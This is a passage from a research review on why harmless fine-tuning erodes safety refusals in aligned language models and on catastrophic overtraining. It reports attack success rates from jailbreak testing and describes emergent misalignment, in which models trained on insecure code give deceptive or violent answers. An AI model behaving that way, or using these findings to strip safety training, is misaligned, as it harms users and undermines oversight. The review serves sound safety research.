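In a further comparison, fine-tuning on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, as in classification, where the aligned model would have written at length. A mismatch in style may therefore be enough to cause a large, damaging update.

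It is less clear that these gradients conflict with safety in particular. Bach and colleagues compared them with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with medium ones, and there was no difference in the middle layers. Models trained on the large-gradient examples did end up with predictions closer to the pretrained model's. This fits elasticity, the proposed tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretraining behaviour, but it could also just mean that these models had changed more during fine-tuning.

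Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning data has to conflict with safety to weaken it. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data, and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 least similar. Attack success still rose to between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the model with the most safety training was slightly less safe after fine-tuning on the supposedly safe examples than after fine-tuning on random ones. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but avoiding the worst examples doesn't prevent the loss. However, the rankings are only relative, so even the least conflicting Alpaca examples may conflict with safety to some degree.

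### Curvature and the fourth-power law

A second account, from February 2026, tries to explain how fine-tuning could damage safety without any conflict at the start. It describes safety behaviour with the Fisher matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,s^{\top}\big], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is a request and $y$ a response drawn from the aligned model. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the model's responses diverge from their aligned form by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, measured as a KL divergence. The eigenvalues of $F$ give the sharpness in each direction. Where an eigenvalue is large, a small step changes the responses a lot, and where it is close to zero, the weights can move a long way without consequence.

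Suppose safety depends on a few sharp directions among billions. A random update would almost entirely miss them, which makes harmless fine-tuning look safe. The curvature account disputes this because training doesn't follow a straight line. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights $\theta_1$, and $H$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, then after a short training time $t$

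$$\theta(t) - \theta_1 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g.$$

The first term gives the initial direction of fine-tuning, and the second describes how the path bends. Even if $g$ has no component along the sharp directions, $Hg$ may have one.

An invented example with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ control writing style and $y$ control refusals, with both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - xy$. At first, the gradient with respect to $y$ is zero, so training changes only the style. But once $x$ is positive, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss, so training starts to change refusals too. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$, which is 0.005 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$. If the damage to safety is proportional to $y^2$, it is about 16 times as large at $t = 0.2$ as at $t = 0.1$.

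The general law has the same form. Let $\gamma$ be the strength with which the bend pushes into the sharp directions, weighted by their sharpness. The movement into them is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$, and the damage is half its square:

$$\text{loss of alignment} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss of alignment by $2^4 = 16$. If the first update already pointed into the sharp directions, alignment would start to degrade sooner, but the damage would grow only with $t^2$, so doubling the time would multiply it by four.

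The law assumes that safety depends on a small number of sharp directions, that the first update barely overlaps with them, and that $\gamma$ is not zero. It also assumes that the aligned model starts at or near the best point for safety, and that training follows the gradient smoothly in tiny steps, whereas real fine-tuning uses random batches and optimisers that rescale each weight's update. Even under these assumptions, the law holds only for a limited period. Very early on, any slight overlap between the first update and the sharp directions outweighs the bend, and later the approximation breaks down. The published proof also leaves an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the fourth power requires the further assumption that this term is negligible.

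The account's proponents checked parts of it in two small chat models. Sensitivity was indeed concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, the weight change usually overlapped more with those directions if the dataset damaged safety. They did not track the damage during training, so the exponent is untested. Attack success rates would test it poorly because they level off. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the rate was 67.0% after training on 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000.

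### A broken link between recognising harm and refusing

Guo and colleagues propose instead that a model can still recognise a harmful request after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising the request and refusing it. They call this link routing and locate it in the model's last layers.

They also estimated the Fisher matrix, using harmful requests paired with refusals. Like the curvature account's proponents, they found sensitivity concentrated in a few directions. But the extra safety training had made the model much flatter, lowering the largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, most middle layers became flatter still, while one block of weights in the final layer became 11.2 times as sharp. In the same procedure on a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding increase was a factor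 of only 1.2.

Guo and colleagues then decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see which opening words it favoured. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model does almost no processing between the final layer's state and the choice of the next word, so copying that state amounts to copying the answer. Copying states from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is better evidence that the later layers matter.

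Safety behaviour also returned quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with more safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with less. Guo and colleagues take these results as a sign that the model's safety knowledge has survived. It may have, but base models also continue an apology as a refusal, so the surviving knowledge could come from pretraining. Giving the same ten examples to a base model would help show whether it comes from pretraining or safety training.

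### Is safety sharp or flat?

In both the curvature and routing accounts, safety depends on only a few directions, but the accounts differ on how it breaks. In the curvature account, the sharp directions exist from the start, and later fine-tuning bends into them. In the routing account, safety training flattens the model, and the sharpness that breaks safety appears near the output during later fine-tuning. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a model can be flat overall and still have most of its remaining sensitivity in a few directions.

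The flattening may also be partly due to how Guo and colleagues measured it. They used fixed refusals as the responses, for requests drawn from the same dataset as the safety training. The Fisher matrix squares each token's gradient, which is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If safety training raised a refusal token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, this alone would shrink the measure by a factor of 100. Some of the flattening could therefore mean only that the model had learned its refusals, and some of the later sharpening that it had begun to give them lower probability. This doesn't readily explain why the final layers sharpened while the middle ones kept flattening, so that pattern is the better evidence for routing.

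Neither set of measurements is enough to tell which account is right. The curvature account's proponents did not compare models before and after safety training. Guo and colleagues did, but they took measurements only before and after later fine-tuning, not during it. A decisive experiment would sample responses from the model itself, measure sharpness every few updates, and check whether movement into the sharp directions grows with $t^2$ and comes before the loss of refusals.

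If the curvature account is right and longer pretraining leaves a model sharper, later fine-tuning should weaken its safety behaviour faster. Whether longer pretraining increases sharpness may depend on how developers lower the learning rate. The routing account gives no direct reason to expect longer pretraining to have this effect, because the weak point it describes arises after pretraining. None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining.

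### The method and length of fine-tuning

How a developer fine-tunes can matter more than how many examples they use. Guo and colleagues compared three methods: training all the weights; LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices; and ASAM, which steers training towards flatter regions of the loss landscape. These are their results for the models with about 10,000 safety examples. All of these models started at 0% attack success.

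| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 67.5% | 57.6% | 68.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 24.5% | 34.2% | 72.6% | 62.8% |
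| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples had removed nearly everything the test measures. A high attack success rate in such a model is weak evidence about safety in particular, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for judging safety and capability together. The LoRA results are stronger evidence because Llama's general knowledge was the same after 5,000 examples as before, yet it now gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests. Its safety declined further as fine-tuning continued.

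The training objective also matters more in longer runs. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives, all with LoRA, and tested the resulting models with five known jailbreak prompts. The models were about equally vulnerable after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, but their vulnerability differed by objective after 200,000 to 400,000. Models trained on mathematics with ordinary supervised fine-tuning or DPO became vulnerable fastest. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO, which combines supervised training with a preference for one answer over another, had the lowest attack success rate (8.7%) but solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with the request, solved 73.5% with an attack success rate of 9.3%.

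The comparison reflects differences in data as well as objectives, because Vennemeyer and colleagues used unsafe answers as the rejected ones in the pairs for ORPO and DPO. This gave both methods safety information that supervised fine-tuning lacked. DPO still became vulnerable, which suggests that the information alone is not enough. The differences between objectives were also small when averaged over all training lengths. On legal questions, the averages for all six ranged from 11.8% to 12.3%, well within the margin of error. Training with a penalty for drifting from the original model, which ought to protect safety, had the highest average on mathematics, at 11.5%.

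Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, which is worse than weakened refusals. A model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give deceptive or violent answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that this comes from fine-tuning for too long (their "overtrained" refers to fine-tuning, not pretraining). They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then had each complete 240 neutral sentences. The insecure code made only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, reliably more misaligned in each of two runs, and three others in one run.

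When misalignment appeared, it came late in learning the task. On average, the model had already learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% by step 8 of 40 and became sharply misaligned only after that. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the problem with little loss of task performance. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

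Early stopping failed when the training data were closer to the harm being measured. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task, on average 38.6% of the way through learning it. Other kinds of misbehaviour appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint, reports that medical fine-tuning made the model invent facts before it became malicious. In OpenAI's experiments for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment also appeared in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning.

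Early stopping may do less to preserve ordinary refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein measure only the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models, so their result excludes any safety loss that fine-tuning itself causes in both. Guo and colleagues measured this kind of loss, and about 25 updates on harmless data caused most of it in their models.

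## Does longer pretraining make a model harder to fine-tune?

To test whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, Springer and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to models with different pretraining budgets. In some cases, performance after fine-tuning rose with the pretraining budget at first and then fell. They call this pattern catastrophic overtraining, and they call the budget at which performance starts to fall the inflection point.

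### Public checkpoints

Springer and colleagues started with three open models whose developers had released checkpoints from pretraining. They used six checkpoints of each.

| Model | Pretraining tokens, first to last checkpoint | Tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04T to 3.1T | about 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08T to 3.9T | about 560 |
| LLM360-Amber-7B | 0.12T to 1.3T | about 190 |

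The researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints separately on three kinds of data. For Anthropic-HH, which has about 180,000 prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer to each, they trained on the preferred answers. For TULU, a mixture of instruction-following examples, they used a random sample of 200,000. For LLaVA, which trains a language model to answer questions about images, they first trained a connector to a vision model and then the whole system. They tried several learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the model that did best on the task it had just learned. Otherwise, a learning rate that suited the earlier checkpoints better could by itself have made the later ones perform worse.

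Springer and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model picks the better of two answers to the same instruction. One answer usually comes from GPT-4, which would beat models this small almost every time. The researchers instead used a model with the same architecture and fine-tuning data as the model being tested, so a score of 50% means the two are level. These scores can be compared between checkpoints of one model, but not between models or datasets. The researchers measured general ability with ten standard benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

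The base OLMo-1B improved steadily on the general benchmarks as pretraining went on. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science questions. It did about as well as checkpoints with 1.5 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints also did worse after fine-tuning on TULU, and Springer and colleagues put the inflection point for both datasets at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

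The location of that point is uncertain. The last three OLMo-1B checkpoints were trained on 1.9, 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens, and the decline appears between the last two. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs for each checkpoint, which reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning. But all three runs start from the same pretrained weights, so averaging them can't rule out that the last checkpoint was unusual for some reason other than token count, such as the learning rate, which had fallen further by then.

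On the image data, by contrast, OLMo-1B got better at answering questions about images the longer it was pretrained, with no decline at 3 trillion tokens. But longer pretraining also made it lose more of its general ability during fine-tuning. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough that extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. Longer pretraining therefore increased the model's sensitivity without reducing its plasticity. The lower AlpacaEval scores may have a similar cause, because a model that has lost some knowledge and reasoning ability will also write worse answers.

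Springer and colleagues found no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This could mean that the decline doesn't occur in larger models, or that 3 trillion tokens is too few for a model of that size. OLMo-1B passed its inflection point at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would reach that ratio at 17.5 trillion tokens, more than four times the budget of the last OLMo-2-7B checkpoint. It is not known whether the ratio determines where the decline begins, but if it does, some small models released since, such as Qwen3 0.6B, are far past that point.

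None of these tests measured safety. Anthropic-HH includes some safety training data ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless"), but Springer and colleagues did not test whether models trained on it refused harmful requests. We can't tell from the 3% drop on AlpacaEval whether refusals rose, fell or stayed the same. They also never fine-tuned the models a second time, so they did not test whether the effects of the first fine-tuning would last.

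### Adding noise to the weights

Checkpoints from a single run differ in learning rate as well as training length. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They used a separate run for each token budget and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The 30-million-parameter model, which they studied most closely, received about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. Even its shortest run was more than six times the compute-optimal length.

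Their simplest test was the noise test for sensitivity, which involves no fine-tuning. The noisy weights were

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the noise and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the weights varied before pretraining began. Layers that started with larger weights therefore receive more noise, but the amount is the same for every pretraining budget. Springer and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 0.0025 to 0.04.

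At any given strength, the noise raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. It doesn't always lead to catastrophic overtraining, because the base model also improves with longer pretraining. The outcome depends on whether sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves, as these invented numbers illustrate.

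| Pretraining tokens | Base perplexity | Rise from weak noise | Total with weak noise | Rise from strong noise | Total with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 40 | 0.2 | 40.2 | 1 | 41 |
| 16B | 36 | 0.4 | 36.4 | 2 | 38 |
| 32B | 33 | 0.8 | 33.8 | 4 | 37 |
| 64B | 31 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 8 | 39 |
| 128B | 30 | 3.2 | 33.2 | 16 | 46 |

Each doubling of the pretraining budget improves the base model by less than the one before, while the damage from noise doubles. The model with noise added therefore improves up to a certain budget and then gets worse. This turning point is at 64 billion tokens with weak noise and 32 billion with strong noise. The real models showed the same pattern, with the turning point coming earlier under stronger noise. If the noise is weak enough, the turning point may lie beyond the longest run, and an experiment would find that more pretraining helps at every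 budget tested.

The damage also grows with longer pretraining when it is measured in loss instead of perplexity. In the table, weak noise adds 16 times as much perplexity at 128 billion tokens as at 8 billion, and about 20 times as much loss. The ratio is larger for loss because the same increase in loss adds fewer points of perplexity to a model that starts with lower perplexity.

### From noise to fine-tuning

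Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, so random noise may predict its effects poorly. Springer and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, including mathematical text, code, social reasoning questions and several classification tasks.

They first used the same learning rate for every pretraining budget, which kept the size of the weight change roughly constant. The results resembled those with noise. For every dataset, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more when pretraining had been longer. With a high enough learning rate, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning fell and then rose as the pretraining budget grew, and perplexity on the new task often did too.

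In practice, developers choose the learning rate to suit the model. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that gave each 30-million-parameter model its best result on the new task, the decline became less general. These are their results for six of the tasks.

| Fine-tuning task | Did long pretraining eventually worsen the new task? | Did it eventually worsen web text? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text (GSM8K) | No | Yes |
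| Python code | No | Yes |
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | No | No |
| Film-review sentiment (MR) | No | Yes |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | Yes | Yes |
| Type of question (TREC) | Yes | No |

Longer pretraining made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general text in four of the six tasks, but worse at the new task in only two. The evidence that these models lose more general ability during fine-tuning (greater sensitivity) is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn less (lower plasticity). Perplexity is also a limited measure of learning. On GSM8K, for instance, it measures how well a model predicts the text of worked solutions, and a model this small could improve at that without solving any more problems.

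The tasks differ because the best learning rate changes with the pretraining budget at a different pace for each task. Suppose sensitivity doubles whenever the budget doubles, and the damage grows with the square of the learning rate. If the best learning rate falls by 30% with each doubling, the damage stays about the same, since $2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$, and the fine-tuned model keeps the full benefit of longer pretraining. If the best rate falls by only 10%, the damage grows by 62% with each doubling and eventually outweighs the improvement in the base model. If the best rate doesn't fall at all, the damage doubles each time, and Springer and colleagues expect the new task to suffer as well.

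A learning rate below the best one for the new task sometimes delayed or reduced the decline, but performance on that task was worse. The size of the decline therefore depends partly on what the developer optimises for. Springer and colleagues chose learning rates only for performance on the new task, which favours larger weight changes than a developer would accept if general ability mattered just as much.

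### Sensitivity and sharpness

The curvature account of why fine-tuning weakens safety depends on sharpness, which is closely related to sensitivity. Springer and colleagues work out the relation for a loss that is exactly quadratic, meaning that it curves by the same amount everywhere. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 1 for each weight and $\lambda$ is its strength, the expected damage is

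$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \lambda\varepsilon) - L(\theta)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, its trace, is the sum of its eigenvalues. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, whereas random noise responds to all of them together. The formula also shows why damage can grow with the square of the weight change, as in the learning-rate example.

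The researchers tested the formula against the measured loss of three 30-million-parameter models, pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. They added random noise to the weights and, separately, moved the weights step by step from the base model to a version fine-tuned to classify news articles. The formula worked well for very small changes, but over the full distance of fine-tuning, the loss was substantially higher than predicted. Sharpness at the end of pretraining can therefore explain only part of the damage, and a model might look acceptable on a sharpness test but still lose a lot of ability in ordinary fine-tuning.

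These measurements are even less directly related to safety, because they track the loss on general text, summed over every direction in which the weights can move. Refusals may depend on only a few of those directions, and sensitivity along those few could rise, fall or stay the same while the total rises. Finding out would require repeating the noise test on a safety-tuned model from each pretraining budget and counting refusals.

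### Why a simple network shows the same decline

Springer and colleagues also prove that longer pretraining can have this effect in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Its two layers only multiply the input by $d \times d$ matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$. In pretraining, the network learns to make the product $W_1W_2$ match a target matrix. This target consists of $d$ separate patterns, or features, each linking one input direction to one output direction. The features' strengths are the target's singular values, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$.

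Earlier research showed that a network like this, started from very small weights, learns its features one at a time, strongest first. A network pretrained for longer has therefore learned more features. The pretraining loss is the sum of $\sigma^2$ over the features the network hasn't learned yet, so learning feature $n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$.

Now add noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight. The network stores a feature of strength $\sigma$ as $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in each layer, and the $\sqrt{\sigma}$ in one layer multiplies the noise in the other. A learned feature therefore amplifies noise, while a missing feature, stored as roughly zero, does not. Learning feature $n$ changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

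$$\tilde{L}_n - \tilde{L}_{n-1} = 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2.$$

The first term is the added damage from noise, and the second is the improvement from pretraining. The damage exceeds the improvement once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$, and the loss keeps rising from then on because every later feature is weaker.

A hypothetical network with $d = 4$ and $\gamma^2 = 0.15$ has a threshold $2d\gamma^2$ of 1.2. If its features have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the threshold lies between the second and the third.

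| Features learned | Loss without noise | Expected loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 22.69 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 11.49 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9.89 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.44 |

Each new feature improves the network when there is no noise. With noise, the network performs best after learning two features and gets slightly worse as it learns the other two. If $\gamma^2$ were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.4, below the weakest feature, and more pretraining would always help. So the decline is inevitable only if the noise is strong enough compared with the weakest features.

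Unlike noise, fine-tuning moves the weights toward a new target. In the theory, the new task has the same features as pretraining but with different strengths. A short fine-tuning run can adjust a feature the network has already learned, but it can't teach the network a new one. This is because the update to each layer is proportional to the weight in the other layer, and both weights are close to zero for a feature the network hasn't learned.

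Suppose a feature has strength 1 in pretraining and strength 3 in the new task. The theory also allows for regularisation, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the pretrained network, which makes a learned feature end up at

$$\frac{\sigma^{\text{new}} + \lambda\sigma^{\text{old}}}{1 + \lambda}.$$

| State of the feature before fine-tuning | Strength after fine-tuning | Squared error on pretraining task | Squared error on new task |
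|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet learned | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Learned, no penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Learned, $\lambda = 2$ | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

With no penalty, a network that stopped pretraining before learning this feature ends up with an error of 1 on the pretraining task, while one that continued ends up with an error of 4. This is catastrophic overtraining for a single feature, and it happens when the new task needs the feature more than twice as strongly as pretraining did. The formal proof requires a factor of four, to leave room for approximation errors. With the penalty, learning the feature improves performance on the pretraining task again, but the network no longer fits the new task exactly. Regularisation thus delays the inflection point but worsens the fit to the new task, much as a lower learning rate did in the experiments.

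The last column of the table shows that, whatever the penalty, learning the feature in pretraining makes the network better at the new task. The theory therefore explains why a longer-trained model might forget more, but not why it might learn less, as happened with RTE and TREC. Springer and colleagues state their results on the decline only for the pretraining loss.

Real language models also differ from this network because their features interact, fine-tuning can create new ones, and a new task rarely consists of the old features at different strengths. The theory is still useful because it predicts that the decline should be worst when fine-tuning relies heavily on features that played only a small part in pretraining. Refusing harmful requests in a fixed style might be an example, but nobody has measured how far refusal training differs from pretraining in this way.

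### How general is the decline?

In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Springer and colleagues called catastrophic overtraining "both fundamental and universal". In the conference version, they only conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal, and they say catastrophic overtraining depends on how the best learning rate changes. The weaker claim fits their evidence better, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no decline and performance on some tasks didn't decline even in the smallest models. They studied only noise and supervised fine-tuning, and left reinforcement learning and pruning (removing weights to make a model smaller) to later work.

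Other research gives mixed support. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 320 billion tokens. The benefit of more pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter in both the base and post-trained models, far below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to decline. With more pretraining, the post-trained models may also have got worse at some tasks. But levelling off is a weaker effect than declining, because the extra pretraining wastes computation without making the model worse.

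*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the token count. This result is about performance on the task being trained, whereas the clearest losses Springer and colleagues found were in abilities the model already had. The same model could show both effects if it learned the new task quickly but also forgot a lot.

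Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU, using three learning rates and three runs per setting. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell as the pretraining budget grew, so the decline doesn't depend on one team's fine-tuning code. But they used the same public model, so their results can't show whether another 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained from scratch, would decline at the same point or at all.

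Patil and colleagues also found that the decline disappeared when they phased out the pretraining loss gradually at the start of fine-tuning, instead of switching to the new data all at once. Their best model on TULU then came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining. The damage therefore depended on how fine-tuning began. How pretraining ends may also matter, since *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to sharpness that builds up as developers lower the learning rate.

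## Is the cause the number of tokens or the way the learning rate is lowered?

As pretraining goes on, the model trains on more text, and developers usually lower the learning rate. Either change could explain why late checkpoints lose more during fine-tuning. If the learning rate is the cause, developers could change how they lower it and keep the benefits of training on more text.

### The edge of stability

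The case against lowering the learning rate starts from the way step size limits sharpness. Consider a loss that depends on a single weight, $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $h$ is the sharpness. The gradient is $hx$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta h x_t = (1 - \eta h)\,x_t.$$

The weight moves towards the minimum only if $1 - \eta h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires the sharpness $h$ to be less than $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If the sharpness is 15, the factor $1 - \eta h$ is $-0.5$, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands half as far away. If the sharpness is 25, the factor is $-1.5$, and every step lands further away than the last. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 doubles the limit to 40, and training becomes stable at a sharpness of 25.

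In a real network, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix takes the place of $h$. Under gradient descent, this eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a regime called the edge of stability. A high learning rate keeps the network out of narrow valleys in the loss, and lowering the rate lets it enter them.

Language models may not follow this rule exactly, because their training uses random batches, usually includes each text only once, and relies on optimisers that rescale each weight's step. The rule also gives only the maximum sharpness at which training stays stable. Halving the learning rate doubles that maximum, but researchers would have to measure sharpness to know whether it then rises.

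### Sharpness and forgetting in public checkpoints

The most common learning-rate schedules lower the rate gradually over most of the run, so it falls as the token count rises. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, developers raise the rate during a short warmup, hold it constant for most of the run, and lower it only near the end. Checkpoints from the constant phase have therefore been trained on different numbers of tokens at the same learning rate.

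Rofin, Varre and Flammarion used this in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They estimated the sharpness of checkpoints from five models by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. In a 14-million-parameter model, small enough to calculate the largest eigenvalue exactly, the estimate closely followed that eigenvalue. Two of the five models, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, were trained with warmup-stable-decay schedules. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

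The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on six general tests. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting was greater in later checkpoints. SmolLM3's forgetting jumped just as its pretraining learning rate began to fall and its sharpness rose.

To see why sharpness might cause forgetting, they also varied the fine-tuning learning rate. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH. At equal training loss, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates did worse on the general tests, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the base model.

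Rofin and colleagues explain this by comparing how much each step lowers the loss with how much it rotates the activations. As a step gets longer, the rotation grows roughly in proportion, but the improvement in loss grows more slowly because the step begins to overshoot. Suppose a short step lowers the loss by 10 units and rotates the activations by 1, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 16 and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 160 units then takes 16 short steps, with 16 units of rotation, or 10 long steps, with 20. If the loss curves twice as strongly, a short step lowers it by only 8 units. The same improvement then takes 20 short steps, with 20 units of rotation, which is the same rotation as doubling the learning rate would cause.

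The researchers treat equal training loss as evidence that the models' weights had changed by equal amounts. But two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of weight change, so low learning rates may protect general ability partly by keeping the total change small.

They also acknowledge that they have not shown that lowering the learning rate during pretraining causes the sharpness, which would require retraining part of a model with a different schedule. Other teams have trained models with different schedules and compared them directly.

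### Pretraining without decay

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares holding the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining with three schedules that lower it, either to zero or to 10% of its peak. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on a general instruction dataset, using the learning rate that worked best for each model. They then averaged each model's scores for instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, adding further tests for the models that had midtraining.

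The table gives the results without decay, relative to the best result that any decaying schedule achieved on the same measure.

| Training before fine-tuning | Parameters | Base-model loss | Base-model benchmarks (points) | Benchmarks after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Pretraining | 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 1B | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
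| Pretraining and midtraining | 8B | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining on 2T tokens | 1B | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| Pretraining on 2T tokens, midtraining on 500B | 1B | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Without learning rate decay, the base model was worse in every case, but the fine-tuned model was better. The base model's perplexity was 5% to 14% higher. The gains after fine-tuning were modest, and a 0.3-point gain on its own could be chance, but the fine-tuned model did better in all six comparisons.

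Learning rate decay also left the 1-billion-parameter models in regions of the loss landscape two to three times as sharp as those reached without decay. Across seven schedules, sharper models scored lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. Seven schedules is a small sample, and sharpness accounts for about half of the variation in their scores.

Yano and colleagues changed the schedule themselves, so their results are better evidence than the jump in SmolLM3 that decay causes the problem. But each comparison is between models with the same budget, so the results don't show whether longer pretraining would also make a model without decay worse after fine-tuning.

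### Sharpness-aware pretraining

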